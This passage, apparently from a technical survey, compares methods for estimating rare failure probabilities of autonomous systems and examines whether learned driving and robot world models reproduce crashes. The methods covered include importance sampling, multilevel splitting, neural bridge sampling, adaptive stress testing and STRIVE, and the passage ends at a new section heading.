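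The variance somewhat overstates how many more draws are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean, keeping the typical error small takes about exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises. The chance errors add 0.005 to D per disturbance, so 1,000 disturbances multiply the required sample by about 150, compared with the 22,000 suggested by the variance. The required sample still grows exponentially with the length of the rollout.

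When weights degenerate in this way, a few rollouts determine nearly all of the estimate, which is then usually too low and occasionally much too high.

### Effective sample size

The standard check for degenerate weights is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where the sums run over the rollouts that failed. If n failures have equal weights, the formula gives n. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it gives about 1. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula from the variance of a weighted average, with some approximations, and recommends it for spotting bad proposals.

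In the one-sided example with a mean push of 1.5, 540 rollouts produce about 270 falls with an effective sample size of about 85. With a mean push of 3, all 540 rollouts fall, but the effective sample size is typically between 1 and 2. The resulting estimate is typically around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is thousands of times too low, so checking the effective sample size works well here.

If the robot also falls below −15, the effective sample size with a mean push of 1.5 is still 85, because the sample is the same. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) reports more extreme cases on a distribution with eight separate peaks. A sampler that reproduced a single peak exactly had an effective sample size between 98% and 99.6% of the maximum, although it missed 87% of the probability. Neural samplers that had learned two of the eight peaks scored 91% to 97% while missing 78% to 87%. The effective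 sample size does fall when a sampler reaches every peak but in the wrong proportions, since the weights then differ from peak to peak.

Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing mode. For any set of points that a tester has tried, another problem gives the same values at all of them but has most of its probability elsewhere. Searching from many random starts helps, but if a mode attracts a share α of the starts, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − α)^R. In one test, 32 starts found four of the eight peaks, the same number that 8 starts found, so the search appeared to have finished. A method for estimating p_fail therefore has to keep using evaluations to search everywhere, or assume something about where failures can lie.

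### Mixtures that keep some nominal samples

The simplest way to keep sampling everywhere is to draw a fixed share of the rollouts from the nominal distribution p, as Dietrich and colleagues did. As Hesterberg (1995) points out in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, this caps the weights. If a tenth of the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 10, whatever the failure set. The tester must be able to compute p(x) and q(x), but needs no gradient, and the simulator only has to output "failed" or "safe".

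The protection is weak for very rare events. In the two-sided example, such a mixture produces a fall below −15 about once in ten million rollouts, so a tester with 540 rollouts gets the same wrong answer as before. Reaching 10% relative error would take about 240 million rollouts, far fewer than 7 × 10²² but five times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

A mixture works far better when the tester knows where the modes are. If half the draws give every push a mean of 1.5 and the other half a mean of −1.5, about 540 rollouts are enough again. Arief and colleagues restate the general theorem for normally distributed disturbances. If the mixture has one component at each dominating point, the number of rollouts needed grows only polynomially in log(1/p_fail). The theorem doesn't apply if any dominating point lacks a component.

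### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Multilevel splitting does without importance weights. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, describe a version with fixed levels of increasing danger, the last of which is failure:

1. Start M rollouts from the nominal distribution and run each until it reaches the first level or ends.
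2. Record the fraction that reached the level, and save the complete simulator state of each at that moment.
3. Pick M starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats, and continue each with fresh disturbances until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat up to the last level, then multiply the fractions.

If a tenth of the rollouts pass each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With M rollouts per level, the squared relative error is roughly the sum over levels of (1 − p_k)/(p_k M), where p_k is the chance of passing level k. Each level contributes 9/M, so the total is 54/M. A relative error of 10% therefore takes M = 5,400, or about 32,000 partial rollouts across the six levels. Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million complete rollouts for the same error. The formula leaves out the resemblance between copies of one ancestor, so the real error is larger.

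The estimate is unbiased if the samples at each level are independent and M is fixed in advance. López and Azarbahram prefer to continue at each level until a set number of rollouts have reached the next one, which runs more rollouts at the hard levels but biases the estimate upwards. The relative bias at level k is about (1 − p_k) divided by that number. With 20 successes per level, six levels with p_k = 0.1 would give an estimate about 30% too high on average.

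Subset simulation uses the same chain of levels for problems where the tester draws all of x at once. Instead of restarting a rollout halfway, it makes small random changes to the x of each survivor. It accepts or rejects each change by a Markov chain Monte Carlo rule, so that the results follow the nominal distribution within the current level. For the two-sided push example, suitable levels for |S| are 5.2, 8.1, 10.4, 12.3, 14.0 and finally 15. Each of the first five levels cuts the probability tenfold, and about 21% of the cases that pass 14.0 also pass 15. The first round contains positive and negative sums in equal numbers, and with thousands of samples per level, some of each sign should survive to the end.

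Neither method needs gradients, but both need a graded score of danger, because a record of only whether each run failed provides no intermediate levels. Splitting also needs a simulator that can stop, save its state and resume with new randomness. It doesn't use a formula for p(x), so it suits learned simulators that can generate the next part of a rollout without computing its probability. López and Azarbahram tested this on a wireless network, where failure meant that delays stayed above a limit for five seconds. They trained a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on 20,000 rollouts from a hand-written simulator. Splitting inside the learned model gave failure probabilities close to those from the hand-written simulator across the range of network loads.

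Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, applied splitting to two cars that move into the same lane at the same time. Their levels were six nested ellipses around each car, from twice its size down to a tight fit, and a rollout advanced when the ellipses of the two cars touched. In the case where collisions were more common, splitting estimated the collision risk at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and plain simulation at 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. When one car could notice the other from about 10% further away, splitting gave 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ and plain simulation gave zero. The agreement at the higher rate is reassuring, but no independent estimate confirms the lower figure.

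Splitting can also lose a failure mode. If some failures develop from states that look safe, few of their ancestors pass the early levels, and a small population may lose them all by chance. In a two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues with two dominating points, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels of splitting with gradual pressure towards failure. Their intermediate distributions have densities proportional to

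p(x) · exp( −β · max(0, f(x) − γ) ).

At β = 0 this is the nominal distribution. As β grows, conditions that end far from failure become less likely, and in the limit only failures remain. The algorithm uses the current samples to choose each new β so that neighbouring distributions overlap.

At each β, the algorithm resamples the conditions and moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a sample like a ball rolling over a landscape. The gradients of p and of the margin set the slope, so samples roll towards failure without drifting into wildly improbable conditions. Bridge sampling then estimates the fraction of total probability that remains from one distribution to the next by comparing both with a distribution halfway between them. A normalizing flow (the reversible network from the previous section) first maps both distributions close to a standard normal, which increases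 their overlap. The estimate of p_fail is the product of these fractions, times the fraction of final samples that fail.

The theorem bounds the squared relative error by at most about 2KD/N, where N is the number of samples, K is the number of intermediate distributions, and D measures how poorly neighbouring distributions overlap. K grows only with log(1/p_fail), so the computation needed for a given relative error grows like the square of log(1/p_fail), compared with 1/p_fail for plain Monte Carlo. The proof assumes that N is large and that the chains mix well, meaning that they explore each distribution thoroughly. It therefore doesn't cover the main hazard, which is a chain that cannot cross from one failure mode to another.

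The methods compared below all had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. The table gives their typical relative error over ten repetitions, computed as the square root of the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report.

| System | p_fail | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
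| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing policy using attention | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy using a world model | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on the test function, which has two separate failure regions. It did worse than plain simulation on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, because the failure region there is so irregular. The MountainCar controller was formally proved to succeed from every starting position at zero speed. The failures appeared when the researchers added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover. The two racing policies had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, although one fails more than twice as often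 as the other.

Neural bridge sampling needs a continuous margin and its gradient. The racing simulator could not supply gradients, so the researchers fitted a statistical model of the margin and used that model's gradient instead. For these two policies, the table shows only the random part of the error, because the true rates were still uncertain even after two million plain rollouts.

### Proposals that depend on the current state

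In the two-sided push example, no single fixed push is right for both kinds of fall. A proposal that looks at the running sum can do better by pushing up when the sum is positive and down when it is negative. Delecki and colleagues build such proposals with a method they call SPAIS. At each time step t, a neural network reads the state s_t and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for the next disturbance x_t. The importance weight of a rollout is

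w = Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

Everything else in the simulation is the same under both distributions and cancels.

SPAIS minimises the same KL divergence as the cross-entropy method but trains on a set of rollouts that it updates each round. For each rollout in the set, it generates a candidate from the current proposal and replaces the old rollout with probability min(1, w′/w). Here w′ and w are the weights of the new and old rollouts, each multiplied by a smooth score between 0 and 1 for how close the rollout came to failure. The score is smooth because a yes-or-no score would be zero for nearly every early candidate. The networks then train on the updated set, and the final estimate uses all the rollouts generated in every round.

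The table shows the average size of the relative error over ten repetitions of 50,000 rollouts each.

| System | Random values per rollout | p_fail | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian at a crossing | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
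| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The true values came from ten million plain rollouts, which contain about 200 to 660 failures, so these values have errors of 4% to 7%. The smallest errors in the last column are therefore about as small as the comparison can measure. For the pendulum and the aircraft, the SPAIS proposals covered both ways of failing, while the cross-entropy proposals favoured one.

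SPAIS needs no gradients through the policy or the simulator. It does need a continuous margin, control over every disturbance, and a formula for the nominal probability of each disturbance given the state. The estimate is unbiased because the normal distributions give every disturbance some chance of being sampled. No theorem guarantees that the networks will find all the modes, so the evidence that they do comes from these four systems.

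### Erring on the safe side

Deep-PrAE, the method of Arief and colleagues, aims for an upper bound on p_fail, so that any error in locating the failures makes the estimate too high. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes one.

Under this assumption, if disturbances of 2 and 3 are safe together, so is every pair between (0, 0) and (2, 3). Each safe rollout therefore shows that a whole box of disturbances is safe, and the method counts everything outside these boxes as a possible failure. The resulting set contains all the real failures, so its probability is at least p_fail.

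These boxes have a jagged outline, and each corner can need its own component in the proposal. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate safe from failing conditions, then makes it stricter until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The conditions it classifies as failing form a set with a smoother boundary. An optimiser finds the dominating points of this set, and importance sampling with one component at each point estimates the set's probability. The sampling needs no further rollouts because it uses the network's classifications.

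Under the theorem, the estimate has at most a small chosen probability δ of falling more than a chosen fraction ε below p_fail. The number of samples needed grows polynomially in log(1/p_fail). The bound still holds with a poor classifier, but it is looser. The first stage needs only failed-or-safe labels from a black box. Besides monotonicity, the theorem assumes normally distributed disturbances. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to other distributions with light tails.

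In the two-dimensional test, with probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, the bounds always contained the true value. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low in this test, although the relative error calculated from its own samples was mostly below 5%. It was accurate with a mixture of two normal distributions. The second test simulated a car following a human-driven car for a minute, with the lead car's acceleration changing at random every four seconds. With 10,000 rollouts, plain simulation found no crashes, while Deep-PrAE gave consistent upper and lower bounds. There was no reference value to check these bounds against, and Arief and colleagues describe the system only as close to monotone, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

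The two-sided push example violates the assumption, because raising every push can turn a fall at S = −16 into a safe rollout. A tester who thought failures occurred only on the positive side would bound only the upper tail, and the supposed upper bound could be about 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, half the true failure probability.

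## How do searches find single failures, and what does finding none show?

Falsification, the search for any one failure, can be treated as an optimisation problem. The optimiser looks for conditions x that minimise the margin f(x) and stops once f(x) ≤ γ.

The margin can come from a formal rule. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing rules such as "at no time are the two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically". A standard method turns each rule into a score, called robustness, that falls below zero when the rollout breaks the rule. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numerical values can dominate this score. The drone margin described earlier avoids this by dividing each distance by its own limit.

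### The worst failure and the likeliest one

In the ten-push example, where the robot falls if the sum S exceeds 15, f(x) = 15 − S has no minimum because the pushes can grow without limit. If the tester caps each push at 4, the minimum is at ten pushes of 4. The robot falls there, but the density p(x) is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of its value where every push is zero.

Most-likely failure analysis instead maximises p(x) among the conditions with f(x) ≤ γ. In this example, the result is the same ten pushes of 1.5, whose density is exp(−11.25), or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, times the density at the centre.

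Optimisers handle such a constraint badly when the only way to check it is to run the simulator. A common shortcut is to minimise a single sum,

f(x) − λ · ln p(x),

where the tester chooses the weight λ on plausibility. In the example the best value of every push is then 1/λ. With λ = 1 the pushes are 1 each, they add up to 10, and the robot stays up. With λ = 0.1 they are 10 each, which would never happen. Only λ = 2/3 gives 1.5, and nobody could know that before solving the problem.

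### Black-box optimisation

The least demanding searches need only the margin of each rollout. Simulated annealing, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues describe, works like this:

1. Run the policy under some starting conditions x and record the margin.
2. Change x at random to get x′, and run the policy again.
3. If x′ is a failure, stop. Otherwise move to x′ with probability exp(−β(f(x′) − f(x))), or with certainty if the margin fell.
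4. Repeat, usually while raising β.

Occasionally moving to a safer x lets the search escape a dead end, where every small change makes the rollout safer even though a failure exists further away. Evolutionary algorithms escape dead ends by keeping a population of candidates that they mix and mutate. All these methods struggle with long rollouts. With ten possible disturbances at each step, a 50-step rollout has 10⁵⁰ versions, and the optimiser receives only one number at the end of each rollout it runs.

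The same loop works on language models. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), one model repeatedly edits a prompt and another rates how badly the tested model's answer departs from its source text. Later rounds of editing produced more than half of the average rise in severity. The paper notes that the prompts are not a sample of what users ask, so a successful search measures the model's vulnerability under pressure, not how often it hallucinates in use. Another problem, particular to text, is that an edit can change the task itself.

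### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses the fact that disturbances arrive one at a time. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an adversary by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. At each time step the adversary picks the next disturbance x_t, and it collects

- ln p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end, where s_t is the state of the simulation,
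- a fixed bonus R if the rollout ends in failure,
- −d if it ends safely, where d is the closest distance to failure.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's density, so among failures the most likely one earns the highest reward. Because the bonus doesn't grow with the severity of the failure, an adversary that can cause a failure can gain only by making that failure more probable, and λ no longer has to be chosen carefully. The bonus does have to be large enough to make failure the best option. In the ten-push example, with d = 15 − S, an adversary with a bonus below 1.25 does best by pushing to a sum of 10, which doesn't cause a fall. With any larger bonus, it does best with ten pushes of 1.5.

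Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state. So their adversary chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, and returned to an earlier state by replaying the seeds from the start. A tree search kept track of which sequences of seeds had worked well, returned to the promising ones, and occasionally tried new ones.

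Tree search, with 2,000 rollouts for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft, found a near mid-air collision in 18. Plain sampling found none when given the same computing time as tree search on a laptop. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. That pilot then climbed as instructed, but was now below the other aircraft.

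Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, all three aircraft received the same climb instruction and so gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in a near-collision under one system but not under the other. Out of 27,000 rollouts kept from 2,700 encounters, 28 failed only with ACAS X, and 39 out of another 27,000 failed only with TCAS, the older system. They find it reassuring that this agrees with ordinary simulation that ACAS X is safer. But the counts are a poor measure of how much safer it is, because the search steered towards failures and the 28 came from only ten encounters. A regulator could instead use the result from ordinary simulation of 75 million encounters, in which the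 near-collision probability was 17% lower with ACAS X.

The method has since spread to self-driving cars, taxiing aircraft and flight management software, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems. Lipkis and Agogino point out its known weakness, which is that with enough training the best failures it returns are all minor variations of one failure. Testers therefore start many separate searches from different initial states, and each search has to relearn what the others have learned.

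### Gradient search

When the simulator is a neural network, one backward pass through the rollout computes how the margin changes with every component of x. The search then repeatedly moves x a little in the direction that lowers f(x) − λ · ln p(x). In the ten-push example, the margin falls by 1 for each unit added to any push, so all ten grow together toward a failure with equal pushes. Without gradients, a tester would need eleven rollouts to learn the same direction, and about 500 for the 500-dimensional highway test of O'Kelly and colleagues.

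The policy is often a program with no usable gradient, which makes failures harder to find. The search can also exploit errors in the learned simulator as readily as errors in the policy. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures this second problem for planners that search a world model for a good sequence of robot actions. In one case, the search came across a working plan for 152 problems, but in 25 of them it ended on a different plan that failed when executed. Wherever the two plans could be compared, the model had rated the failing one better. A search for failures runs the same risk, so each failure it finds needs checking in the reference environment.

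A diffusion model produces a vehicle's path by starting from noise and removing it over many small steps. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers this process with gradients from an adversarial score, so the finished path threatens the test car while still coming from a model of ordinary driving. The tester picks the adversary by hand, the driving policy stays a black box, and the test car reacts as the scene unfolds.

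### Searching inside a traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a search for traffic scenarios that make driving policies crash. Its traffic model represents each vehicle's next six seconds of motion as a short list of numbers, the latent vector z. A prior network estimates how likely each z is, given the map and the vehicle's recent motion. A decoder network turns the latent vectors of all vehicles into paths that obey a simple model of how cars steer and accelerate.

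The search starts from a recorded scene and changes the latent vectors, so even a poor guess decodes into something that moves like a car. Each step of the search does the following:

1. Decode the latent vectors into paths, and run the real policy among the other vehicles.
2. Adjust the latent vector that stands for the test car until its decoded path matches what the policy did. This gives a differentiable stand-in for the policy.
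3. Move the other vehicles' latent vectors to bring one of them closer to the test car, with penalties for improbable vectors, for straying from the recorded scene, and for hitting each other or leaving the road.

At the end of the search, the stand-in was off by 1.23 metres on average, compared with a car length of about four metres. Searching a scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes. Estimating the gradient from repeated rollouts would have been about 40 times slower.

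The recorded data that Rempe and colleagues used contain no collisions, so with a strong plausibility penalty the vehicles hardly ever crashed into the test car. They therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the test car. This matters for interpreting the results, because the surrounding traffic stays plausible but the vehicle that causes the crash is constrained by little more than the laws of motion.

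On a rule-based policy, the search produced collisions in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% in the same scenes unmodified. The policy is not at fault in some crashes, such as when several vehicles box the test car in. Rempe and colleagues therefore ran another optimisation that kept the other vehicles' paths fixed and looked for a path that let the test car avoid the crash. They found one in 86.8% of the collisions and discarded the rest. Head-on crashes were the most common type, probably because this policy could not change lanes, a design limit that the search exposed.

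Several newer systems save computation by leaving the policy out of the search. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) runs the scene once with ordinary traffic, records the test car's path, picks a physically plausible path for another vehicle that would conflict with it, and runs the scene again. A learned image generator supplies the camera views, which lets the platform test policies that drive from images. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares attack methods using the same sequence of recording, attacking and re-running. The shortcut works best against a policy that doesn't react, because one that brakes early in the second run won't be at the planned point of conflict when the other vehicle arrives.

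### Should a search care about likelihood?

Lee and colleagues argue for a plausibility term with an example: an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no policy could avoid the crash. In most domains some failure is nearly always possible, so finding one is unsurprising. *RCG* (2025) makes the same criticism of recent driving tests, where methods that optimise too hard for closeness to a collision often produce adversaries that drive unrealistically.

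Rempe and colleagues measured the effect of STRIVE's traffic model by comparing STRIVE with a search that had no traffic model and adjusted one vehicle's acceleration and steering. Where both caused a crash, the simpler search's adversary accelerated about twice as hard (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²) and left the road more often (16.5% against 10.8%). Of its crashes, 73% were avoidable, against 84% for STRIVE. STRIVE's adversaries were also rated much more probable, but the ratings came from STRIVE's own traffic model, so the accelerations are better evidence.

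Someone looking for design flaws may reasonably want to find every failure first and consider how likely each one is afterwards. p(x) is least reliable far from ordinary conditions, which is where failures occur. Lipkis and Agogino note that neglecting a small correlation between successive disturbances can keep random sampling from finding a real failure mode.

Fixing the failures a search finds can make a system worse in ordinary situations. Rempe and colleagues retuned their rule-based policy on a mixture of ordinary scenes and generated crashes. Its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% on held-out generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% on ordinary ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the generated scenes occur, which the search can't measure. Giving the policy separate settings for dangerous situations brought the ordinary rate back to 4.6%. The ACAS X developers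 faced a similar tradeoff, since guarding against sudden, reckless climbs also means issuing more unnecessary alerts.

Even a search that rewards likelihood is only a weak guide to which kinds of failure are most probable, because it compares densities, not probabilities. Suppose the robot in the ten-push example also falls whenever any single push exceeds 4.9. The most likely fall of this kind has about half the density of ten pushes of 1.5, so a search for the most likely failure returns the ten equal pushes. But the probability that at least one push exceeds 4.9 is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, against 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ for the large sum, so single hard pushes cause over 80% of the falls.

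Absolute densities are even more misleading. If there are twenty pushes instead of ten and the threshold rises to 21.2, the chance of a fall stays the same, but the density of the most likely fall drops by a factor of nearly 10,000. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision and use it only as a relative measure. Lipkis and Agogino call such values meaningless even in relative terms and warn that readers may take them as evidence of tiny risk. "Meaningless" seems slightly too strong, because within one simulator the density does show which of two exact sequences of equal length is more likely, though not which kind of failure is more common.

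### From a search to a probability

A good proposal distribution centres on the most likely failure, so a finished search is a good starting point for estimating the failure probability. In a 2023 paper, Lipkis and Agogino at NASA train an adversary that proposes a disturbance for any state. They then run new rollouts, drawing each disturbance at random as usual and shifting it by the adversary's proposal in 95% of steps. Leaving the other 5% unshifted limits the importance weights.

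The test was an aircraft that drifts at random for ten steps and fails if it lands too far to the left or right of the runway's centre-line. This is nearly the same as the two-sided push example, and the exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes and ten million further rollouts, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 20 trillion rollouts to match that standard error. The estimate depends on how well the adversary is trained, and it was consistently too low when training stopped early. From any one starting state, the adversary also steers only toward the more likely kind of failure.

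Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), drop the importance weights. They define a family of distributions with densities proportional to

p(x) · exp( β · d(x) / ln θ ), for θ between 0 and 1,

where d(x) is the closest distance to failure during the rollout and β is a scale that the tester sets. Like the family in neural bridge sampling, it runs from the nominal distribution (θ near 0) to failures only (θ near 1). A method from physics called path sampling then gives the logarithm of the failure probability as an average over the whole family:

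ln p_fail = −E[ β · d(X) / (θ · (ln θ)²) ].

To compute it, they draw a random θ, run a Markov chain through the matching distribution, and average d along the chain, then repeat for many values of θ. Each chain starts from the failure that the search found, because a chain started from random conditions could spend most of its time just reaching the failure region.

The worked example is a drone that loses height if random gusts add up. It is the push example with five pushes instead of ten and the same threshold of 15. The true probability is 9.85 × 10⁻¹², which has a natural logarithm of −25.34. Ten million rollouts gave an estimated logarithm of −25.48, so the estimated probability was 13% too low. The estimate was this close partly by luck, since the standard error of 0.575 in the logarithm corresponds to a factor of 1.8 either way. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates tended to be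 too high, by about 0.7 standard errors.

This problem is simple enough to solve with much less computation. The most likely failure is five pushes of 3, and by the formula used earlier for ten pushes, a proposal centred there needs about 770 rollouts for 10% error. Path sampling is more useful for longer rollouts and more irregular failure regions, where weights degenerate. In Lipkis and Agogino's other example, a sign error in a drone's controller creates such a region, made of narrow diagonal corridors where the controller fails to correct the drone's position. The adversary found the corridors in about 10,000 episodes, while ten million plain rollouts produced no failures. Lipkis and Agogino did not estimate a probability for that case, so the evidence for the method's accuracy still comes from the example with five gusts.

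### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they say they can't tell whether those encounters were safe or the search missed something. Their results suggest that it missed some, because the number of encounters in which it found a failure kept rising as they allowed more computing time. Tree search of this kind converges on the best answer as the number of rollouts grows without limit, but that doesn't guarantee it will find the best answer within 2,000 rollouts.

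A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence that failures are rare than the same number of plain rollouts without a failure. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 plain rollouts without a failure put p_fail below 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, because they are independent draws from the nominal distribution. A search's 100,000 rollouts are neither independent nor drawn from that distribution. They may all lie in one small region where the margin fell at first and then stopped falling.

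Testers sometimes report coverage instead. One measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in the space of conditions that contains no tested point. Corso and colleagues call it hard to compute in many dimensions. Testing on a fine grid is also impractical, since ten values for each of ten pushes would require ten billion rollouts.

Tested points can rule out failures between them only if the tester knows how fast the margin can change. In the ten-push example, the margin f(x) changes by at most √10, about 3.16, per unit of distance. A rollout with no pushes has a margin of 15, so no condition within 15/3.16 = 4.74 of that point can fail. Random conditions land outside that ball 1.3% of the time, so this single rollout proves that p_fail is at most 1.3%. Reaching the same bound with the 3/n rule would take about 230 clean rollouts. For a neural-network policy acting on camera images,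 such a limit is usually unknown, and the margin can jump when a detector stops recognising a pedestrian. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists under the conditions the proof covers, but only for systems small enough to analyse exhaustively.

Lipkis and Agogino suggest a safeguard that takes little compute: running plain Monte Carlo alongside the search, even if the Monte Carlo runs never produce a failure. Ten million rollouts without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the landing aircraft's failure probability. This bound is almost a million times the true value, but it doesn't depend on what the adversary learned.

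## Do learned simulators reproduce failures at all?

Every method so far relies on the simulator to produce a failure whenever the conditions would cause one in reality. Importance sampling and adversarial search make dangerous conditions common, but neither can find a failure that the simulator never produces.

Suppose a developer replaces the physics in the ten-push example with a network trained on ten million recorded rollouts. In about ten of them the pushes add up to more than 15, enough to make the robot fall, but a person walking beside it catches it each time, so the record contains no falls. A network that fits this record perfectly keeps the robot upright whatever the pushes. If a tester then gives every push a mean of 1.5 and runs 540 rollouts, about half will have sums above 15 but none will show a fall, so the estimated failure probability and its standard error will both be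 zero.

### Why the records end safely

Crashes are rare on public roads, and collecting many of them on purpose would be unacceptably risky. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) adds that driving data contain few crashes partly because the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. The data do include dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end without a crash, which the paper calls survivorship bias. This is worse than a gap in the data, because a model trained on these records learns that dangerous moments end safely, instead of merely lacking evidence about how they end.

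Robot-arm datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and their makers often filter out the failed attempts, as Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiraBench*. Collecting failures deliberately is slow because a failure can depend on a particular combination of motion, object position and contact. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) note in *FailureGen* that capturing this variety takes many runs of the physical robot. Even in a physics simulator, where it is easy to run many episodes, a good policy rarely fails, and mostly on the same few tasks. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran one robot policy for 8,000 episodes on ten tasks and got 238 failures. Two tasks accounted for 62% of them, and one task had none.

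Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can fit such data without learning the effect of actions. Suppose the record contains only one action for each situation s, namely a = π(s). For any model f(s, a) that predicts success, the model h(s) = f(s, π(s)) ignores the action it receives but makes the same prediction on every recorded example, so the two have the same training error. A real network may still learn the effect of actions by generalising from similar situations.

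Training on paired examples changes this. Suppose each pair shows the same situation, with one action that led to success and another that led to failure. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best prediction is one half, which gives a loss of ln 2 per example, or 2 ln 2 per pair, under the usual logarithmic loss. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero, so training now favours using it.

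### Half a second before a crash

The driving study tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, which generate a short video of a drive from a camera image and the car's path. It used 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents that involved the car carrying the camera. The researchers started each model about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact, and gave it the image at that moment and the path the car really took, but no information about how the other road users would move. People then watched the generated videos and noted whether a collision happened.

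Both models generated more collisions as the impact came closer, but the share stayed low. Half a second before the impact, when the conflict is already visible in the image, they generated a collision in 9% and 12% of cases. The researchers also trained their own model, the neutral world model, on a mixture of routine driving and real accident videos. Its training loss gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. Of its 15,639 training clips, 6,194 showed a crash.

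| Model | Collisions generated 0.5 s before a real crash (100 clips) | False collisions, uneventful clips from the accident footage (50 clips) | False collisions, routine city driving (100 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

The researchers sorted the crash-free videos by how the crash failed to happen:

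- The car with the camera left the path that the model had been given, for example by slowing or stopping before the conflict. This was the most common way for both Vista and GEM.
- The other vehicle moved in step with the car, or the whole scene froze, so the gap between them never closed.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of the picture.

For each model, nearly two-thirds of the 100 cases were either departures from the path or gaps that never closed. In one recording, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide. In Vista's simulation the van vanished, and in GEM's the car stopped.

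Unrequested braking is probably the worst of these errors for someone testing a policy, because the simulator replaces the policy's dangerous action with a safe one and the tester credits the policy with a stop it didn't command.

The neutral world model had an advantage in this test because its training videos came from the same accident collection as the test clips, though from different recordings. It might have learned that footage of this kind ends in a crash. But on the 50 uneventful clips from the collection, it generated a collision in only 8% of cases, so it responds to the situation on the road and not just to the look of the footage.

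### Policies that fall only outside the simulator

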